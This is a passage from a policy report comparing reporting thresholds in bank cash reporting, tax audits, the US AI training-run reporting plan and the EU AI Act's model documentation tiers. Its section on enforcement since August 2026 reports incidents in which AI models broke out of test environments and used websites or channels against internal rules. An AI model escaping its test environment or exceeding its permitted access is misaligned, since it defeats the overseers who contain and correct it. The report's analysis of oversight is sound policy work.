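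Banks can exempt some regular business customers from reporting, which should remove many of the least useful reports. Larger banks told GAO that they seldom do, because documenting an exemption and reviewing it every year costs more than filing. FinCEN's figures imply an average cost of $3.40 per report. Several banks disputed this and put the cost between $10 and $81.

### Splitting deposits, and reports of suspicion

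Someone with $18,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Each deposit would be legal by itself, but splitting the money to avoid a report is a federal crime called structuring. Since 1987, banks have had to add up the cash transactions they know one person made, or had others make, in a single day, even at different branches. Splitting the money over several days gets around that rule but leaves a pattern in the account.

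Banks report such patterns in a separate document, the suspicious activity report, which Congress authorised in 1992. They also use it to report signs of money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. The reporting threshold for banks is usually $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect. There is no minimum when the suspect is on the bank's staff. The main difference from a cash report is that someone at the bank has to judge that the transaction looks suspicious.

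Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. Investigators opened reports of structuring through the portal more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022. This count includes repeat visits, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for cash reports, but it suggests that investigators are much more interested in structuring reports. Many officials told GAO that the cash threshold helps them because criminals know about it. A launderer who deposits $50,000 at once generates a cash report, and one who divides it into six deposits to avoid that report risks a suspicious activity report instead.

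GAO estimated that 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicion reports but no cash reports. Yet 76% thought that a higher cash threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime. Both could be true, since some suspicion reports exist only because people were trying to avoid the cash threshold. Suspicion reports also depend on the judgement and honesty of the institution filing them, whereas a fixed threshold gives a dishonest bank fewer excuses for not reporting.

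### Attempts to change the cash threshold

Members of Congress have mostly pressed for higher thresholds. The STREAMLINE Act, which a group of senators introduced in October 2025, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000, roughly double some of the suspicious-activity thresholds, and require the Treasury to adjust them for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). FinCEN's April 2026 proposal dealt with anti-money-laundering programmes and left the thresholds unchanged. Members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN that they were "deeply disappointed".

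The cash threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the committee that his department was working on increases. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported that the Treasury might also consider how long a bank had known its customer. In November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of cross-border transfers (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

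The government has lowered the threshold where it sees more risk. From March to September 2026, money services businesses in listed areas near the southwest border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to PolicyRisk. The border order and Bessent's idea both make the threshold depend on something besides the amount. That seems sensible, because the amount alone is a poor guide to which reports investigators will open.

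### What random audits can find

Bunching just below a reporting threshold shows that some people are avoiding it, but not how much wrongdoing there is below it. A tax authority can estimate the amount of wrongdoing by auditing a random sample of returns. Henderson and colleagues described how the US National Research Program, which supplies the data for the IRS's audit formula, examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year.

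Suppose a tax authority oversees 100,000 firms and its risk score marks 5,000 of them as high-risk. It audits all 5,000 and finds 1,000 evaders, a yield of 20%. It then audits 950 of the other 95,000 at random and finds 38 evaders, or 4%. That rate implies about 3,800 evaders among the lower-scoring firms, give or take 1,200, compared with 1,000 in the high-risk group. The authority should still send most of its auditors to the high-risk firms, where an audit is five times as likely to find an evader. But it now has an estimate of how many evaders the score misses, and it can look for what the 38 have in common. If half of them are repair shops that report no employees, it can add that pattern to the score.

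An authority can sample some types of firm more heavily than others, provided that it knows each firm's chance of selection and weights the results to match. A firm with a 1 in 50 chance of selection represents 50 firms in the results. Poor records of how the authority drew the sample would therefore undermine the estimate. The IRS has been piloting AI models to choose returns for the research programme, and GAO found in 2024 that it had not finished documenting them. The missing material included the models' key components and technical specifications, according to Accounting Today's *IRS tries to use AI to close tax gap*.

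GAO also criticised the IRS for not analysing why its examiners miss unpaid tax. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, the research audits pointed to $145 billion a year in unpaid tax from individuals who under-reported what they owed. The IRS then applied a statistical correction for problems its examiners had missed, which raised the figure to $278 billion. Almost half of the estimate is therefore tax that no examiner found. Random selection prevents a bad risk score from biasing the sample, but it doesn't make auditors better at finding unpaid tax.

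Results from ordinary audits can also improve a risk score. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) urged the IRS to use these results more in its AI selection models. Ordinary audit results can't replace a random sample, though, because they come mostly from returns that already looked suspicious.

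### Which lessons apply to AI developers

As with transfer pricing, the parallels with AI developers are inferences. The most obvious difference is that there are only a few dozen developers, too few to produce a smooth curve like the one for which Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez needed hundreds of thousands of accounts. But with so few, a regulator could ask each developer near the threshold for its training logs, which no tax office could do with every small firm.

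Developers also have more control over their size than a shop does over its sales. They plan a large training run in advance and can stop it at a chosen point, so any bunching below the threshold could be very precise. But a smaller run produces a weaker model. Trimming a run by 5% makes little difference, while a developer that wants to use three times the threshold would have to give up most of its run. Honest avoidance should therefore come mainly from developers whose plans put them slightly over the threshold, whereas a developer that lies about its compute can avoid it with a run of any size.

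A regulator could catch some false reports by comparing reported training compute with chip rental, electricity use and spending, all of which should rise with it, much like the Spanish comparison of sales with costs. A developer that rents its chips resembles the metalworks, because another company has a record of the transaction. One that owns its data centre is more like the restaurant, although its purchases of chips and electricity would still leave records.

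Rules that count the stages of a model's training together serve the same purpose as a bank's daily total of a customer's deposits. Legislators could also prohibit developers from splitting a run to stay below a threshold, as American law does for deposits. Proving a developer's intent would be difficult, since there are ordinary technical reasons to train in stages. Cloud companies could help with developers below the threshold by reporting suspicious activity. However, banks can learn what is normal from millions of routine transactions, while a cloud company sees far fewer large training runs and may not know what its customer is training.

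Random audits would need to sample items within a developer, such as model versions, safety tests or internal incident reports, rather than developers themselves. A large developer has many of these, so an auditor could draw 200 incident reports at random and check whether staff had classified them correctly. The auditor would learn about the quality of that developer's records but nothing about developers below the threshold. If the regulator audited two of 45 small developers at random each year, each would have a 4.4% chance of selection, which might deter some carelessness even if the regulator learned little.

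## The US plan to have large training runs reported, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the US Department of Commerce to make companies report their largest AI training runs. The department surveyed some companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the department never finalized the rule. The plan would have required developers to report before they trained a model, when the government could still ask how they intended to train it.

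### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broad-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies had to keep the government informed about the training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

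Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it is trained, so the order used training compute as a stand-in until the department set its own conditions. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order gave no reason for the lower threshold, but even a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

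Under a separate part of the order, the department had to propose requiring American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Like the Spanish customer declarations, these reports would have come from the other party to the transaction.

On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys defence industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The bureau's questions can be partly inferred from a later comment letter by SIIA, a software trade association. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development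 of Advanced AI Models* (2024) objected to how the questions dealt with pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators, and warned that the benchmarks covered by the questions would go out of date.

Developers notified the U.S. Department of Commerce of red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The document does not give the number of companies or describe anything the department had done with the information.

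### From a survey to a standing duty

The law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out that under the bureau's existing rules, nobody had to report anything until the bureau sent them a survey. So the bureau had to know whom to ask. The September 2024 proposal would have required developers and cluster owners to identify themselves (Federal Register, 2024).

The proposal applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It covered universities and non-profits as well as businesses, but not foreign companies training models abroad. It kept the order's main compute threshold but changed some of the other conditions.

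| What triggers a report | Order's interim thresholds, 2023 | Department's proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second, with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second; no single-site condition |

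A cluster at that threshold would need about 320,000 A100 chips. It could perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

Notices would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. A developer that decided in March to start a large run in September would mention it in its April notice, which would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one, though it could ask for more time to clarify. The questions would have to cover the same subjects as the order, and the bureau could add others.

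A developer that had filed a notice and then had no large runs or clusters to report would have had to confirm this every quarter. After seven confirmations in a row, it could have stopped until it had something new to report.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the new survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person.

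### A notice first, questions afterwards

Developers would first have sent the bureau a short notice, and the bureau planned to send a questionnaire to every developer that did. The notices would not have ranked developers, but the questionnaire answers might have shown which ones needed a closer look. With at most 15 respondents, questioning all of them was reasonable, and the bureau could have changed its questions as the technology changed without rewriting the rule.

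Because the reporting duty began when a company planned a training run, a company also could not avoid reporting a model by keeping it for its own staff. For a run planned well ahead, the bureau would have had between three and six months' warning, depending on where the start date fell in the quarterly cycle. It could have asked about security before training produced any weights that could be stolen. Red-team results could only have come in later reports, since the tests need a trained model.

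The reporting schedule worked less well for sudden decisions. A developer that decided in late July to start a run in August could finish it by September, before its first notice was due on October 15. The detailed answers might not arrive until late November, and the proposal set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions. Several research and advocacy groups that supported reporting noticed this gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) proposed extra reports of significant surprises and a reporting interval based on the length of large training runs. Palisade Research wanted notice within five days of any major gain in capability that posed an imminent security risk.

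### Arguments over burden, compute and legal authority

Industry groups mostly accepted the idea of reporting but disliked how often it would be required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), called the bureau's figure of 333 hours per company a vast underestimate. It wanted one or two reports a year, and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would need input from the computing, testing, forecasting and legal teams. It also treated 333 hours as the bureau's maximum, but that figure assumed 15 companies. If only five had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

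Neither figure is large for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which backed the quarterly schedule, also called the cost minimal next to that of building large models. The industry's more practical complaint was that the proposal did not make clear whether an unchanged cluster needed a full report every quarter. CCIA suggested a short confirmation instead.

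The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the bureau should use performance thresholds instead of a compute threshold, because some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless, while more dangerous ones may need less. But performance could not have replaced compute, because a developer cannot measure the performance of a model it has yet to train. The bureau could have added a performance test after training to catch capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The think tank also worried that it may be unclear who owns or possesses the weights in open-source projects. That problem is real, but few informal groups of volunteers could have paid for a training run large enough to be reported.

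Other commenters thought that companies' own accounts would not be enough. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that an average would hide, along with anonymous profiles of the testers. SIIA feared that too much data would make the reports less useful to the bureau. Palisade proposed a short summary that non-experts could understand. Combining a summary with a right to demand the raw data would have met both concerns, much as the OECD separated its brief country reports from the files behind them.

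Chaudhry and Palisade wanted a confidential channel for employees, and Palisade also wanted the bureau to interview staff from several teams every quarter. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed opening the channel to outsiders too. Employees and outsiders could have revealed an omission that the bureau would not find by reading the company's own report.

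Critics in Congress questioned whether the president could demand the reports. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. At a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. The attorneys general argued that the law lets the government promote production, not regulate a new technology. But the Institute for Law & AI noted that the order used the law's information-gathering powers, not its power to compel production. Those powers explicitly cover reports, record-keeping and inspections for studies of defence industries, so the legal case for a survey was fairly strong. A quarterly duty with no end date was a bigger step. The bureau justified it by the armed forces' need for reliable models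 and made little mention of the wider public.

Mace also repeated a warning that foreign hackers could use the collected data as a target list. Both supporters and opponents of the rule thought email was a poor way to send the data.

### Applying the five tests

The rule would have covered very few models at first. Kumar and Manning counted only two public models above 10^26 FLOP even in April 2025, so the bureau would have learned little about most of the strong models already in use. This was partly deliberate, since the bureau wanted to learn about the next generation. Leaving biological models to a separate survey was a more serious omission. Unless that survey also became a standing duty, the bureau would have had to find the developers of biological models itself, and they may be small laboratories that are harder to identify than a few large technology companies.

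The proposal included no audits, so there would have been no audit yield to measure. The law behind it allowed inspections, but the bureau planned only written questions and answers. Someone could have used the answers to choose what to audit, such as a model with alarming test results and weak security, but the proposed text did not assign that job to anyone.

Bunching was probably a small risk as long as the duty involved only paperwork. A company was unlikely to weaken an expensive model to save a few hundred hours of staff time, though it might if it expected reporting to lead to stricter controls. The wording also left room for developers to avoid reporting by splitting up training. Suppose a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeded the order's threshold, but if each stage counted as its own "training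 run", neither would have triggered the proposed rule. The definition covered both kinds of training but didn't say whether to add them together, and CCIA complained that it was unclear. The seven quarterly confirmations would have been a useful safeguard, because a developer that had crossed the threshold once could not simply stop reporting. However, a developer that had never filed a notice owed no confirmation, so the bureau could not have inferred anything from its silence.

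Cluster reports offered a partial check on whether developers had disclosed their runs. If a company reported a huge new cluster but no large run, the bureau could have asked what the cluster was for. But a cluster with less than a third of the threshold capacity, which its owner would not have had to report, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months at 40% of its full speed. Chaudhry's proposals would have narrowed this gap by requiring developers to name the hardware they used, and requiring chip-makers and data centres to report large sales and holdings.

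The plan was easier to keep up to date than a threshold fixed in statute would have been. The order told the department to update its technical conditions regularly, and the bureau expected this to limit the number of companies reporting as the industry grew. But because the plan relied on executive power, it was also easy to abolish. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, but Congress did not do so before Trump took office. Days after rescinding the order, the White House told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under it that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

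In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they share it with other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. This approach is closer to what the Center for Data Innovation had wanted, but it can be used only once there is a model to test. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory.

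## The European Union's two levels of model documentation

The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller developers than the American plan, which would have covered at most 15 companies and almost none of the models already in use. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must document it, wherever they are based. Providers of the most powerful models must also manage those models' risks and report to the authorities. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The tiers apply to models, so a company can need only basic documents for one model but full risk management for another.

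Each level has a training-compute threshold. A model trained with less than about 10^23 FLOP normally falls outside the model rules, although other parts of the Act may cover products that use it. The basic documentation duties usually apply above that figure. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

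### Who sees which document

Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's current text, lists the basic documents. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains what goes into them and also describes the duties for systemic-risk models.

| Document | Who owes it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: design, training and testing, data, computing power and energy used | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for open-source ones | Kept up to date and produced when the AI Office asks |
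| Information for companies building on the model: capabilities, limits, technical requirements | The same providers | Given to those companies |
| Copyright policy | All providers of general-purpose models | Kept and applied |
| Summary of the training content | All providers of general-purpose models | Published, on the AI Office's template |
| Notification that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP | Providers of systemic-risk models | Filed within two weeks |
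| Model evaluations, including adversarial tests, and risk assessments | Providers of systemic-risk models | Kept; companies that sign the Code of Practice also file a report on each model |
| Reports of serious incidents | Providers of systemic-risk models | Filed without undue delay |

The Act sets few rules on how long providers must keep these records. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. Most of the other periods come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form that marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. They keep old versions of the form until ten years after the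 model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

Ten years is far longer than most models stay in use. Old versions of the documentation could still be useful in an audit, because an examiner could compare what a provider wrote at release with what it wrote after something went wrong.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as starting with its large pre-training run, and treat anything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. The provider must update the existing documentation as the model changes, instead of starting a new file for each update.

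At the lower level, the public summary is the only document the AI Office can read without requesting it. The summary describes training content, but not what the model can do or how the provider tested it.

### How 10^22 became 10^23

Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't depend on compute. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede an EU law) adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should qualify, but it gives no figure for the amount of data.

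In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed using training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to the draft, models with a billion parameters that generate text or images typically took about 10^22 FLOP to train. The office would therefore presume that text and image generators above that figure were general-purpose and those below it were not, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

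The final guidelines came out three months later with a threshold ten times as high. The Commission explained in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the draft's reference models purely for research. It removed these models from the list because it considered them unrepresentative of those the Act was meant to cover. The eight that remain, all unnamed, used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Six are above the new threshold, one is roughly on it and one is below.

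Under the rule of thumb, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches the old threshold at 1.7 trillion training tokens and the new one at about 17 trillion. Smaller models can still cross the new threshold if they train on enough tokens. One of the eight has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission also weakened the legal force of the compute threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version no longer mentions presumptions. Training with more than 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, is now an "indicative criterion", because the Commission considers compute an imperfect proxy for generality. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the rules if it only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the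 weather. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose. The draft had suggested that a model trained only on computer code might be too narrow to count, but the final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a kind of text.

An indicative threshold gives developers less reason to keep training runs just below it, because stopping a run at 9 × 10^22 FLOP does not guarantee an exemption. It is also harder to enforce, because providers decide for themselves whether their model is general enough, and a provider that decides it isn't has nothing to file. The AI Office would have to notice the model and question the decision.

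### Open-source models and small firms

A provider that gives its model away does not have to prepare technical documentation, supply information to companies building on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Commission reads the conditions strictly. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Charging for access also disqualifies a model, as does offering it only on the provider's own website with advertisements. But a provider may sell optional support, and its licence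 may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and are already transparent. They are partly transparent, since anyone can download the weights and test what the model does, which is more than an auditor can usually do with a closed model. But the weights reveal little about the developer's training methods or safety test results, and the exemption removes the duty to document either. If the AI Office became worried about such a model, there might be no file to ask for, and it would be too late to recall every copy.

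Small firms get less help than the Act's language implies. A recital says the model duties should take account of a provider's size and allow simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies. The guidelines turn very little of this into definite rules. They disregard payments between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets) when deciding whether a model is free. They also promise "particular consideration" to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, and further work on criteria that smaller developers could check easily.

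The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of turnover from small firms. The €15 million limit applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €20 million in turnover, that is three-quarters of a year's sales, whereas 3% would be €600,000. The Commission would have to keep any actual fine proportionate.

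### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Developers allocate chips to a large training run well before they start it, so the Commission wants them to estimate the model's total training compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must track the total and notify the Commission if they learn that the model will cross the threshold.

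In a short notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number. A developer that decided in late July to start a run in August would have to notify by the middle of August under the European rule, but would not have had to file until mid-October under the American proposal.

Notifying providers can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but they bear the burden of proving that the model, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced models. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to include details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. It will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't count as a reason for exemption, because someone still needs to check a dangerous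 model's safeguards, even if they are good.

The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If it rejects them, the model has been a systemic-risk model since it met the threshold.

Rebuttal could partly correct for the 10^25 FLOP threshold becoming outdated. The guidelines treat "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, so the provider of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might have no case one year and a good one two years later, when the leading models are much stronger. But the Commission must decide each case separately, and it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply before rejecting its arguments. As more companies pass the threshold, the AI Office could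 spend much of its time on models it has little reason to worry about.

### Designating a model below 10^25

The Commission can also move a model into the upper tier regardless of its compute. Under the current text of Article 52, it may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that run as agents.

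Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model that met the conditions for the upper tier but whose provider failed to notify it. In that case the duties apply from the date the model met the conditions, and the provider may face a fine.

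This power could make up for much of what a compute threshold misses, because the Commission could apply the same scrutiny to a small, cheap model with dangerous abilities as to the largest ones. But the Commission has to find that model first, and providers in the lower tier do not file the information it would need. It has to rely on public benchmarks, the panel, complaints and whistleblowers, or request technical documentation from a provider it already suspects.

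Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission published the full list, outsiders could point out models that should be on it but aren't.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. If each counted as the provider of a new model, the lower tier would include many firms that had made only minor changes. The Commission therefore treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

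Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, so a single fixed figure would have made it riskier to adapt large models. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to what the change did, as a later comparison of modified models shows.

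A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full risk duties, because the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of so large a change.

A company can become a provider without modifying a model. If a foreign developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU and another company builds the model into a European product, the second company takes on the provider's duties. It may have no access to the training records needed to meet them.

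### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for the first year. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They don't have to retrain a model or recover lost information about its data if that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

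Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and other information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The Commission held such dialogues during the first year and says that most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed the Code.

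The formal requests began within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received the requests.

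Incidents seem to have influenced who received a request. *EU-Kommission* (2026), the German trade site etailment's summary of reporting by Heise, links formal requests to several cases in which models had broken out of their test environments. Some involved OpenAI models that used websites or communication channels against the company's internal rules. A Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' accounts, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

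If that report is right, the companies questioned were chosen from the upper tier, partly because they had visible problems. That approach is sensible, but it depends on problems becoming visible. The companies asked about copyright had instead drawn attention because their summaries were missing.

Whether a provider has signed the Code also affects how closely the AI Office scrutinizes it. Under the guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information and model access, because the office knows less about how they comply. They should also report their measures to the office without being asked, although Orrick notes that the guidelines give no legal basis for this. Refusing to sign may be a reasonable warning sign among the largest developers, but it is weaker evidence about a small company that lacks the legal staff to deal with the Code. Signing doesn't show that a developer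 is careful, since careless developers can sign just as easily.

According to Mondaq, well-supported complaints from companies that build on a model are likely to lead to inquiries. These companies receive part of the documentation, so they are among the few outsiders who can compare it with how the model behaves.

The AI Office may not have enough people to follow up on everything it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

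### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but left Articles 52 and 53 unchanged, including the documents that model providers owe, the two-week notification and the open-source exemption. The Commission had also proposed letting somewhat larger companies use the simplified technical documentation available to small ones, but this concerns high-risk systems and doesn't reduce the documentation required for general-purpose models.

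The important change for large developers is that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider or corporate group develops both, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. A typical example is a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. For these systems, the office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. It has narrower powers over the models themselves, which it can evaluate and request information about.

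The difference could matter in an audit, since an inspector examining a chatbot on site may come across records about the model behind it. It is unclear how far the office could use those records in a case about the model. A developer that sells access to its model but makes no product of its own would not be open to such an inspection.

### Whether the burden falls on the right firms

Critics of the tiers can point to the low cost of entering the lower one. One of the Commission's reference models took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 57,000 chip-hours, or $114,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which a start-up can afford. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million at the same price, which is a lot for a university but far less than the leading developers spend.

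Critics say the upper threshold covers too many models and also misses some capable ones, and the Commission has been under pressure to update it. Many of the models that Kumar and Manning expect to pass it by the end of 2028 will be well behind the best models at the time. The developer of a capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, does not have to assess its risks unless the Commission designates the model.

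The Commission defends using compute mostly on practical grounds. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers can estimate before training begins. The AI Office considered benchmarks in 2025 and found them too immature to classify models reliably. It wanted a test that the many companies unsure of their status could apply cheaply, and it called compute the best available measure for legal certainty. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add other indicators, without a new law.

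The European Union has a better argument for the lower tier, because the basic documents mainly serve purposes other than limiting danger. A hospital software company that builds on someone else's model needs to know the model's limits even if the model could never help anyone make a weapon, and authors want to know whether a developer used their books. For those purposes, $114,000 worth of computing is a defensible threshold, and a small provider with paying customers should be able to describe its product to them.

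The same documents are much less useful for helping the AI Office choose which providers to examine. The office could address this with little burden on small firms by having every provider above 10^23 FLOP file a few details when it releases a model, such as the training compute, a handful of benchmark scores and whether anyone outside the company had tested it. Providers already have to record most of this in their technical documentation. The requirement would need to include open-source providers, since they are the ones who might otherwise have no file for the office to request.

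## California and New York: duties set by computing power and revenue

In California and New York, a developer's revenue determines whether it has a short list of duties or a long one, whereas in the EU revenue has little effect on which documents a provider must prepare. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the legislature has rewritten it to use California's definitions.

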